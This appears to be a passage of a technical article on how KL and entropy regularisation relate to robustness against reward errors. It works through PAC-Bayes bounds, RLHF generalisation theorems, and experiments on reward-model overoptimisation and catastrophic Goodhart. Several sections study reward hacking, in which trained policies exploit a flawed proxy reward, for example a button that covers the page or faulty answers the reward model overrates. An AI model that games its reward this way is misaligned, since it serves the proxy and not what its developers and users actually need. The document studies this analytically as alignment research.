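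Suppose two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1. The Gibbs policy takes the first action with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27. The worst-case Δ is 0.38 for the first action and −0.62 for the second. Subtracting Δ makes both rewards 0.62, so the agent's expected reward is also 0.62, compared with 0.73 under the original estimates.

An agent that always takes the first action has an expected reward of 1, but the adversary can lower this to almost 0.31 by making the unused action's reward very large. A uniform policy gets 0.5 at worst. The Gibbs policy has the best worst case because its actions have equal rewards after the perturbation. If one action were still better, the agent could gain by choosing it more often.

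A large reduction for one action requires a larger increase elsewhere, because exponentials magnify positive amounts. The adversary can lower the reward of action a by at most ln(1/ρ(a))/β. This limit is higher for actions that the reference policy takes less often and for smaller values of β. For any β, the average reduction under ρ can't be positive, so the adversary can never lower the reference policy's expected reward.

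Ortega and Lee (2014) found an earlier form of this result for single decisions in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. In their version, the adversary has no fixed limit but incurs a penalty equal to the average of e^(βΔ) under the reference policy. The adversary's best choice differs from the one above only by a constant, which does not affect the agent's policy. Ortega and Lee also proved that the perturbed rewards are equal, and compared this to a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy leaves the other indifferent among the options they use.

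### Policies that act over many steps

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved a much more general result for sequential decisions. It covers any objective that is a concave function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. These objectives include rewards with any convex penalty, such as the one in soft actor-critic, and imitation learning, where the agent copies demonstrations without a reward function. The best value of the objective equals the outcome of a game in which an adversary picks a new reward function and is penalized for departing from the original.

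Husain and colleagues also proved that the regularised policy is optimal for the adversary's reward function, but so is every other policy under a technical condition that soft actor-critic meets. Under that condition, the adversary's reward for an action plus the discounted value of the next state is the same for every action in a state. Similarly, any policy would earn 0.62 in the two-action example if the adversary's choice stayed fixed. The regularised policy's advantage is that the adversary could do more harm to any other policy by adapting to it.

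Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which errors the adversary may choose. For a KL penalty, the restriction from the single-step case applies separately in every state. They also cover α-divergences, a family that includes KL divergence and the divergence behind Tsallis entropy. Some of these divergences allow a policy to drop an action completely. The perturbed rewards then need not be equal, because the dropped action's perturbed reward can remain lower than the others.

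At the help desk, with β = 5 and a uniform reference policy, the worst-case adversary makes both actions worth 0.47 for a reopened request and 0.755 for a new one. These are the values F from the soft Bellman equation, and here they are guaranteed rewards. For a reopened request, the adversary lowers the value of calling a technician by 0.13 and raises the value of a standard reply by 0.47.

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the adversary's choices in a grid where an agent gets 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping in water. When the agent is just to the left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for stepping towards the goal and raises the rewards for stepping towards the water. A strong penalty lets the policy withstand large changes of this kind but lowers its guaranteed value. With a weak penalty, the policy is almost deterministic and withstands only small changes.

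### Which errors can the adversary choose?

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) derives the penalty from a set of possible reward errors. In each state, the penalty is the largest amount by which an error in the set can lower the policy's expected reward. For example, if the errors in a state form a vector that can point in any direction but has length at most α, the penalty is α times the length of the vector of action probabilities. That length is 1 for a deterministic policy and about 0.71 for a policy that chooses evenly between two actions.

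In the two-action example, randomising helps under this penalty only when α exceeds 1, the difference between the two rewards. With α = 0.5, always taking the first action guarantees 0.5, while the 0.73/0.27 policy guarantees only 0.34.

To reproduce a KL penalty, Derman and colleagues let the set depend on the policy. Each Δ(a) can be at most (1/β) ln(π(a)/ρ(a)), regardless of the errors for other actions. If these separate limits were fixed, the penalty would be their average weighted by the action probabilities, which is linear in those probabilities. KL divergence is not linear in them, so the limits have to change with the policy.

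Brekelmans and colleagues avoid this for KL divergence by restricting the errors for all actions in a state together. Their set depends only on ρ and β, and it contains all of Derman and colleagues' set. In the two-action example, Derman and colleagues' separate limits for the Gibbs policy are 0.38 and −0.62, so the second action's reward must rise by at least 0.62. These limits exclude an estimate with no error, which the joint restriction allows because E_ρ[e^0] = 1. Both sets give the same worst case and penalty, so the value of the regularised objective does not identify a unique set of errors.

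Entropy bonuses cause a similar problem. Many reinforcement-learning methods add a bonus for the policy's entropy, which is the average of ln(1/π(a)) under the policy. With M actions, the entropy equals ln M minus the KL divergence from the uniform policy. An entropy bonus therefore gives the same policy as a KL penalty with a uniform reference, but the objective is larger by (ln M)/β. In the example, the entropy objective is 1.31, which is more than either action's estimated reward. Those estimates could be correct, and then no policy would earn 1.31 on average, so the objective isn't a guaranteed minimum.

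Without the reference policy, the restriction becomes Σ e^(βΔ(a)) ≤ 1, and the worst case is Δ(a) = (1/β) ln π(a). This is never positive, so the adversary has to raise both rewards to 1.31, adding 0.31 for the first action and 1.31 for the second. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) used a restriction without a reference policy in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, this is why that paper's analysis suggested that a policy might not be robust to its own training reward, and that stronger regularisation could make it less robust. Neither conclusion holds when the penalty is a KL divergence.

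### How sampling noise fits into the adversary's set

The same argument leads to a PAC-Bayes bound. The candidates are now whole policies, the prior P replaces ρ, and λ replaces β. The error for a policy π is its overestimate, Δ(π) = r̂(π) − R(π). The PAC-Bayes proof used A, the average of e^(λΔ(π)) under P. If A is at most 1, the adversary's set contains these errors, and otherwise the set has to be larger to contain them.

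Hoeffding's lemma and Markov's inequality together limit how much larger. With probability at least 1 − δ, ln A is at most λε, where

ε = ln(1/δ)/λ + λ/(8n).

On such a data set, subtracting ε from every error brings the exponential average down to 1 or less. The duality then applies to the reduced errors, and restoring ε gives

R(Q) ≥ r̂(Q) − KL(Q‖P)/λ − ε,

which is the linear PAC-Bayes bound. In the earlier example with λ = 250 and a divergence of 5 nats, ε accounts for 0.043 of the margin and the adversary for the other 0.02.

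*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) includes such an allowance in its adversarial guarantees. It enlarges the set by a budget ε and subtracts the same ε from the guaranteed return. Eysenbach and Levine's reward theorem has a positive budget but subtracts nothing. However, for a single decision, their equality holds only when the budget is zero.

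For policies that act over many steps, the PAC-Bayes argument applies the restriction to whole trajectories. If each state had its own limit, sampling noise could break the limit in one of them even when the average over trajectories was within its limit.

The linear bound is loose unless the noise does as much harm as the adversary's errors would. This requires Q to give each policy a probability proportional to P(π)e^(λΔ(π)), so that the posterior follows the noise exactly. A Gibbs posterior does this when it chooses among equally good policies, because all the differences between their estimates are noise. If some policies are better, as in the minefield with one better lane, the posterior partly follows real differences, and the bound overstates the harm for the same KL divergence.

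The adversarial guarantee holds with certainty for every error in the stated set, but it doesn't give the probability that the real error is in that set. The PAC-Bayes argument gives that probability only for errors from sampling noise. Someone who applies the duality to a wrong reward function therefore has to justify the set another way.

### Would a designer choose this set?

A designer is more likely to know that each reward could be wrong by at most, say, 0.2 than to know an exponential average of the errors. If every action's reward can be 0.2 too high at once, every policy loses 0.2 in the worst case, and the policy with the highest estimated reward is still the best choice. Adding a KL penalty would only lower the chosen policy's reward. Derman and colleagues likewise note that if the set of possible rewards is fixed and has separate limits for every state and action, there is a deterministic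 optimal policy.

The wording that made a "solved" button cover the page is also outside the standard set. Suppose it is one of ten wordings and its clicks overstate its true reward by 0.2, while the estimates for the other nine are exact. With a uniform reference policy, the average of e^(βΔ) exceeds 1 for every positive β, because no other estimate is too low to offset the error. At β = 5, a budget of about 0.03 would include this error in the set. If clicks overstated all ten wordings by 0.2, the budget would have to be 0.2, and the KL term would cover none of the error.

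The reference policy therefore has to reflect knowledge about the errors. A KL penalty makes sense if the designer trusts the estimated reward on average over the reference policy's actions and expects the largest overestimates for actions that policy rarely takes. These assumptions may be reasonable when the reference policy produced the data used to learn the reward. Choosing a uniform reference policy for convenience gives the designer no reason to believe them.

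*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* describes a more direct way to use knowledge about the errors. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) is about training language models on human feedback, and its adversary changes the designer's beliefs about each reward, paying a KL cost for doing so. If κ is the inverse temperature for this adversary, the designer replaces the uncertain reward of an answer with

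−(1/κ) ln E[e^(−κr)],

where the average is over the designer's beliefs about r. An answer with a known reward of 0.6 keeps that reward. If another answer is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0.4, its average is 0.7, but with κ = 5 its adjusted reward is only 0.53. The designer would now prefer the known answer, whereas a KL penalty with a uniform reference would still favour the uncertain one. The strength of this adjustment is separate from the penalty on the policy, and the two need not be equal. The method requires believable uncertainty estimates for the reward, but a designer can at least check those against new human judgements.

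When a designer does have a suitable set, the duality can save a lot of computing. Derman and colleagues evaluated a fixed policy in a small grid with uncertain rewards and transitions. Searching for the worst case at every step took 54.8 seconds, while using the equivalent penalty took 0.02 seconds and gave the same values. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the duality to objectives that account for reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide learning.

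### Does regularisation help in experiments?

Eysenbach and Levine tested robustness to reward errors on four simulated control tasks. Agents trained with and without an entropy bonus could both earn high ordinary rewards, but only those trained with the bonus did well on the worst-case reward. This result adds little evidence, because the test used the worst case from the theory, r(a) − ln π(a). The average of that reward under the policy is the expected reward plus the entropy, which is what the agents with the bonus were trained to maximise. A test with reward errors from another source, such as mistakes by human raters, would be more informative.

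Their tests with altered environments did not depend on that formula. In one, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search program looked for the most harmful displacement of the hole. Agents trained with and without entropy both succeeded almost every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the agent trained with entropy solved the task, and with larger displacements neither could. In another test, Eysenbach and Levine moved a puck after 20 steps of a pushing task. Only the agent with the largest entropy coefficient handled the larger movements.

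These results support using regularisation against some physical disturbances, but the reward duality alone does not explain them. Eysenbach and Levine's separate theorem for changed dynamics requires training on a different, pessimistic reward that includes the logarithm of the original reward. Ashlag and colleagues prove that no entropy bonus can exactly reproduce the worst case over a set of possible transition probabilities.

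The kind of randomness also matters. Ashlag and colleagues note that rewarding random actions often produces small variations around one main route, which fail when a large obstacle blocks that route. Rewarding the agent for visiting a wide range of states can spread its behaviour over several routes. In their manipulation task, agents trained this way often got around an obstacle placed on the best path. The benefit was smaller when the agents had few trial runs for estimating how often they visited each state.

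Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested noise in the agent's observations, not in its rewards. They trained ten agents without noise at each of five entropy levels to control two chaotic systems, then added noise to the observations. On the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection, noise reduced performance less as the entropy level rose. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, moderate levels helped, but the highest made the policies more sensitive to noise.

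In these experiments the entropy bonus fell to zero after a quarter of training, so all the agents had the same ordinary objective after that. The adversarial guarantee for a regularised objective therefore can't explain the differences between the final policies. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues found that the more robust policies tended to have smaller network weights and to change less sharply when their parameters changed. This suggests that early randomness led training towards smoother policies.

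## What if the reward is wrong and not merely noisy?

A KL penalty can be a sensible guard against a wrong reward when the reference policy produced the data used to estimate that reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, roughly meets this condition. A language model writes several answers to each prompt, and people choose the better of two. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, use it to score answers, and train the language model to write answers that score highly. They usually add a KL penalty for departing from the original model, which is the reference policy. In the terms used so far, a prompt is a state, a whole answer is an action, and the score is the estimated reward.

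The reward model may be wrong because it learned from too few comparisons or because the people who made them share a bias. Training makes this worse because the language model begins to write answers unlike those that people compared, and the scores for such answers may be much less accurate.

### Three errors in one bound

Kenton Tang, Yuzhu Chen and Fengxiang He treat these problems separately in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. Their target is the average true reward of a policy π minus KL/β, where KL is the divergence of π's answers from those of the reference policy ρ. A developer can only measure a substitute, which uses the learned reward on n prompts with k answers each. The developer also estimates the divergence from the log ratio ℓ = ln(π/ρ) of each sampled answer, and clips ℓ to between −τ and τ because extreme values make training unstable.

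Tang and colleagues replace one imperfection at a time. Going from the sample to infinitely many prompts and answers removes the sampling error. Undoing the clipping removes the KL-clipping error, and replacing the learned reward with the true one removes the reward-shift error. The total error is at most the sum of the three. For rewards between 0 and 1, their Theorem 2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q over the model's parameters satisfies

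sampling error ≤ (1 + 2τ/β) × [√(c/(2n)) + √(c/(2nk))], with c = KL(Q‖P) + ln(8/δ),

reward-shift error ≤ E_Q[C] × e,

KL-clipping error ≤ E_Q[E_π|ℓ − clipped ℓ|]/β.

Here e is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the kind of answers it learned from. The coverage coefficient C measures how strongly the new policy favours answers that were rare in those data. Subtracting all three limits from the measured objective gives a guaranteed minimum for the true objective, and therefore also for the true reward, which exceeds that objective by KL/β.

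Suppose the developer uses 10,000 prompts with four answers each, and that δ = 0.05, β = 10, τ = 5 and KL(Q‖P) = 50 nats. The sampling error is then at most 0.157. With a million prompts, it would be at most 0.016, but the limits on the other two errors would stay the same.

KL(Q‖P) appears only in the sampling error, so making it small does not correct a reward model that overrates a certain kind of answer. The divergence in the training objective compares distributions over answers rather than over parameters. It may limit the harm from a wrong reward, but showing this would require a separate argument.

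Raising τ reduces the KL-clipping error but increases the sampling error, because it widens the range of the measured objective. According to Tang and colleagues, the best compromise for a fixed policy clips about 14% of the log ratios for 1,000 prompts with four answers each, and about 4% for 10,000 prompts. They acknowledge that choosing τ from the evaluation sample makes this a rule of thumb, because their theorems assume a fixed τ. They also work out how many answers to generate per prompt with a fixed amount of compute. If every answer takes the same compute, one answer per prompt is best. If processing a new prompt takes eight times as much compute as writing an answer, the best number is 8^(2/3) = 4.

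### Two gaps in the proof

The sampling term contains ln(8/δ), while the square-root form of the PAC-Bayes bound contains ln(2√n/δ). The appendix doesn't justify the apparent improvement from dropping √n. Its proof applies Markov's inequality for a single λ, which has to be fixed before seeing the data, but then picks the best λ separately for each posterior.

The step is harmless when the developer knows the divergence in advance. If the developer chooses one of 20 saved versions of a model, the divergence from a uniform prior is always ln 20 = 3.0 nats, and with the figures above the sampling error is at most 0.060. For other posteriors, the developer can restore the usual logarithm, which raises the earlier limit from 0.157 to about 0.163.

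The other gap concerns the sampled answers. The basic PAC-Bayes proof evaluates every policy on the same data set. Here each policy generates its own answers, yet the proof averages over all policies in the prior as if they shared a single sample. Tang and colleagues treat the answers as independent given the policy, but do not say how one sample can be used for all policies.

The developer could fill this gap by drawing a list of random numbers for each answer before choosing a policy, and having every policy use that list to pick the answer's words. The prompts and random numbers then form one data set that does not depend on the policy, and each policy's answers still have the right distribution. Alternatively, the developer can choose Q first and then draw a fresh policy from Q for every answer. Because the answers played no part in choosing Q, the term with nk needs no KL divergence.

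### A stability bound that assumes the true reward

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) bounds the sampling error without a prior or a posterior. It uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much the result of training can change when one prompt in the data changes. If no single prompt has much effect, performance on the training prompts is a good guide to performance on new ones. The paper's bound on the shortfall from the best policy shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, and does not grow directly with the number of parameters.

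The result relies on the strong assumptions that the true reward is a linear function of known features and that the training prompts cover nearly all the directions in which those features vary. Ordinary gradient ascent needs about n² steps to achieve the 1/√n rate, or a million steps for 1,000 prompts. The stochastic version, which uses one prompt at a time, needs about n⁴ steps, or a trillion. Li and colleagues tested the rates only in small simulations.

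More importantly, Li and colleagues assume that training uses the true reward. Their method recovers the true reward's parameters exactly, given enough varied prompts, because the rewards it learns from contain no error. The bound therefore has no equivalent of Tang and colleagues' reward-shift term. Li and colleagues warn that applying the bound in safety-critical settings without allowing for a misspecified model could underestimate alignment errors.

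### The coverage coefficient

The reward-shift bound follows from a short calculation. Let Δ be the estimated reward of an answer minus its true reward. Its average under the new policy π equals the average of (π/ρ) × Δ under the reference policy ρ, by the same reweighting as in importance weighting. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, then gives

E_π[Δ] ≤ C × e, where C = √(E_ρ[(π/ρ)²]) and e = √(E_ρ[Δ²]).

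C² equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, which is the average under ρ of (π/ρ − 1)². If the policies π and ρ are the same, C is 1.

Suppose the reference policy gives one answer with probability 0.001, and training raises this to 0.5 while scaling down the probabilities of all other answers by the same factor. Then C² is 0.5²/0.001 + 0.5²/0.999 = 250.3, so C is about 15.8. A reward model with a root-mean-square error of only 0.05 could therefore overrate the new policy by as much as 0.79.

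This limit is somewhat too high, because reaching it would require an error of 1.58 on the favoured answer, and errors can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the true worst case, the error is 1 on that answer and 0.039 on all the others, so the average overestimate is 0.52. Even so, a reward model that looks accurate on the reference policy's answers can give the wrong reward to half of the new policy's answers.

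Prompts can shift as well as answers. If programming questions make up 5% of the prompts people labelled but 20% of those in use, the shift in prompts alone contributes a factor of 1.21. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most this factor times the largest policy factor for any prompt. This bound helps a developer identify which kind of shift is responsible for a large C.

Long answers are a more serious problem. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and the new policy changes each token's probabilities slightly, so that each token independently multiplies C² by 1.05. Then C² is about 17,300 and C is about 132, so an error of 0.05 gives a vacuous limit of 6.6. The KL divergence adds across tokens instead of multiplying, and for small changes like these it is roughly 5 nats.

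The reward model's error e is also typically not directly observable, as Tang and colleagues note, because people's comparisons show which answer they prefer but not its true reward. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt would change e but leave all predicted preferences unchanged.

If trustworthy judges can give true rewards, a developer may do better to have them score the new policy's answers. With 1,000 independently chosen prompts, one answer to each, and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.039 and needs neither C nor e. However, each new policy needs a new set of judgements.

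### A limit based on KL divergence

The change-of-measure inequality gives another limit on the overestimate, and this one uses the divergence that RLHF penalises. Suppose that under the reference policy the error Δ has mean m and is σ-sub-Gaussian. This means that, for every number t,

E_ρ[e^(t(Δ − m))] ≤ e^(t²σ²/2).

A normally distributed error with standard deviation σ satisfies this exactly, and other errors satisfy it if extreme values are at least as rare. Setting h = tΔ in the change-of-measure inequality and dividing by t, for positive t, gives

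E_π[Δ] ≤ m + KL(π‖ρ)/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2KL)/σ, so

E_π[Δ] ≤ m + σ√(2KL(π‖ρ)).

Here we can choose t after seeing the policy, unlike λ in the PAC-Bayes proof. The assumption holds with certainty for every t, so no unlucky data set can make it fail for the t we choose. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same steps to bound how far the true reward can rise, and traces the square-root dependence to Russo and Zou's work on selection bias.

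In the example, the KL divergence is 0.5 × ln 500 + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.999) = 2.76 nats. If m is 0 and σ is 0.05, the average overestimate is at most 0.05 × 2.35 = 0.12, while the bound from the coverage coefficient is 0.79.

If t is fixed at β, the true reward is guaranteed to be at least the estimated reward minus KL/β minus ε, where ε = m + βσ²/2 is the budget from the worst-case argument. The KL penalty in RLHF could provide this guarantee. For m = 0, σ = 0.05 and β = 10, ε is only 0.0125.

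The gap between 0.12 and 0.79 comes entirely from the assumption about extreme errors. If σ is 0.05 and m is 0, no answer with a reference probability of 0.001 can have an error above σ√(2 ln 1,000) = 0.19. A root-mean-square error of 0.05 alone does not rule out an error of 1 on such an answer.

Suppose the reward model gives full marks to a kind of answer that deserves none and scores everything else correctly. The reference policy writes such answers once in a thousand times, so the standard deviation of the error is 0.032, which looks safe. If training raises the frequency to 0.5, the average overestimate becomes 0.5, about four times the supposed limit of 0.12. The smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition for this error is 0.27, which makes the correct limit 0.63. The coverage bound gives 15.8 × 0.032 = 0.50, almost exactly the actual overestimate.

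Neither formula helps a developer who doesn't know about the fault. If judges check 500 of the reference policy's answers, there is a 61% chance that they see no faulty answer. The estimates of e and σ would then both be zero.

### Errors with heavy tails

The KL limit fails if the error has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The average of e^(tΔ) is then infinite for every positive t, and the change-of-measure inequality gives no limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, for any heavy-tailed estimated reward, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average estimate and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, so the danger is real and not just a weakness of the change-of-measure argument.

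Their construction moves a little probability to the most overrated answers. For example, suppose the error of the reference policy's answers exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1. The new policy behaves like the reference policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise writes answers with errors above a million. Its average error rises by 1,500, but the KL divergence is only 0.034 nats, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more likely the answers become. The overrated answers become 10¹⁵ times as likely, which has a logarithm of only 34.5. Weighted by their probability of 0.001, they contribute 0.0345 nats.

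If the true reward has light tails, such a small divergence barely changes its average. The policy then appears excellent but is no better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

The theorem does not apply to rewards between 0 and 1, since a bounded error can't strictly be heavy-tailed. But the range alone guarantees only that σ is at most 1, and the limit is then vacuous once the divergence reaches 0.5 nats. Kwa and colleagues regard an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it can take large enough values and follows a heavy-tailed distribution over its range. They show that harmful low-divergence policies exist, but not that training will find them.

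Their tests of two open reward models were fairly reassuring. The scores of 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 in average score at a divergence of about 13 nats. These results aren't conclusive, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences and the tests measured scores rather than errors.

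Kwa and colleagues also have a positive result: if the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. The last step of the printed proof assumes this conclusion, but a simple direct argument works when the exponential averages are finite. The Gibbs policy multiplies the probability of an answer by e^(β × estimated reward), which equals e^(β × true reward) times e^(βΔ). Because the errors are independent of the true reward, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of true rewards. The true reward therefore rises with β as it would if the reward model were perfect, although the estimate rises faster.

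Selecting answers with ever higher estimated rewards can stop improving the true reward, even if the error averages zero for every true reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for answers with true rewards between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. As selection becomes stricter, most of the selected answers are mediocre ones with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say the average true reward of the selected answers approaches 0, but a direct calculation gives 1. Much better answers exist in either case.

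### Chi-squared penalties

If the coverage coefficient determines how reward errors grow, penalising it directly may be safer than penalising KL divergence. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes this and calls the KL penalty too weak. For rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to e^β, compared with about 1 + β under a chi-squared penalty. At β = 20, these factors are about 485 million and 21.

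In this invented example, a prompt has three kinds of answer. Faulty answers have a true reward of 0, mediocre ones 0.5 and good ones 0.9. The reward model estimates the mediocre and good rewards correctly but gives faulty answers a reward of 1. The reference policy writes faulty answers with probability 0.001, mediocre ones with probability 0.699 and good ones with probability 0.3. The chi-squared penalty here is half the average of (π/ρ − 1)² under ρ, divided by β.

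| β | Faulty answers, KL penalty | True reward, KL penalty | Faulty answers, chi-squared penalty | True reward, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.80 | 0.3% | 0.79 |
| 20 | 2.4% | 0.88 | 0.5% | 0.90 |
| 60 | 57% | 0.38 | 0.9% | 0.89 |

The faulty answers reach half of the probability at β = 57 with a KL penalty, but only at about β = 5,000 with a chi-squared penalty, which gives the developer a much wider range of safe values. The chi-squared penalty would hold back a rare excellent answer just as much, so its advantage depends on rare answers having the least reliable scores.

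Huang and colleagues implement the idea as a small change to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a policy on people's comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Where DPO uses the logarithm of π/ρ, their method χPO uses the ratio plus its logarithm. They prove that, with a suitable β, the learned policy's true reward falls short of any chosen comparison policy's by an amount of order

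√(C² × ln(N/δ)/n),

where n is the number of comparisons, N is the number of policies the method can choose from, and C is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy. As with pessimistic choice from logged data, poor coverage of bad policies does no harm.

The best β depends on C, which the developer doesn't know. A β chosen without knowing C still gives a guarantee, but the shortfall then grows in proportion to C² instead of C. The order of magnitude also omits a constant that grows exponentially with the range of the reward, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable certificate.

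The theorem also concerns errors that disappear with more comparisons. It assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two true rewards. If people consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, the method learns that preference. Huang and colleagues' method therefore protects against reward noise that is worst where data are scarce, but not against reward misspecification.

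### Measured overoptimisation

Experiments can show how much a learned reward overrates a policy if some other measure stands in for the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the policies with the gold model.

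As optimisation continued, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. One method of optimisation was best-of-n, which writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence from the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. With d = √KL, the average gold reward, measured from the original model's, was close to

d(a − bd) for best-of-n, and d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning,

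where a and b depend on the reward model and its data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

The gold reward falls, so the proxy cannot simply be the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Such noise would slow the gold reward's rise but never reverse it. Kwa and colleagues think the likely cause is dependence between the error and the true reward, since the reward models they tested seemed to have light tails. When an answer exploits the proxy, the features that raise its score may also make it bad.

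The best-of-n formula subtracts b × KL, while the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL, so the gap between them grew faster than √KL over the measured range. If a developer fitted σ to the gap at small divergences, the KL limit on the gap would be too low at larger ones.

In these experiments, adding an explicit KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold reward, and its effect resembled early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

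*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. When GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold reward, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

More recently, Aouad and colleagues studied how the safe divergence depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They used 1,000 prompts with 600 answers each, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold reward was roughly proportional to √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence in nats. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than growth proportional to M or √M.

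The logarithm has a simple origin in their mathematical model, where the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the policy has no information about the rest. If a fraction p of all answers suits a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

s√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Suppose each answer suits only one of the 1,000 prompts, so p is 0.001. With 300,000 comparisons, the data can support a divergence of about 6.4 nats and a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations. With 30,000, the figures are 4.1 nats and 2.9 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons raise the maximum gain by only a quarter.

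Aouad and colleagues accordingly recommend increasing the permitted divergence in proportion to ln(pM). This is a useful starting point for choosing a KL budget, but it does not guarantee the true reward of any particular policy. The formula levels off when K exceeds the logarithm, whereas a real policy's true reward may fall. In these experiments, as in those of Gao and colleagues, the gold model that produced the labels also scored the result. The proxies' errors came from limited data, model size and, in some runs, random labelling noise. A bias shared by human labellers would affect both the labels and the final scores, so experiments of this kind could not detect it.
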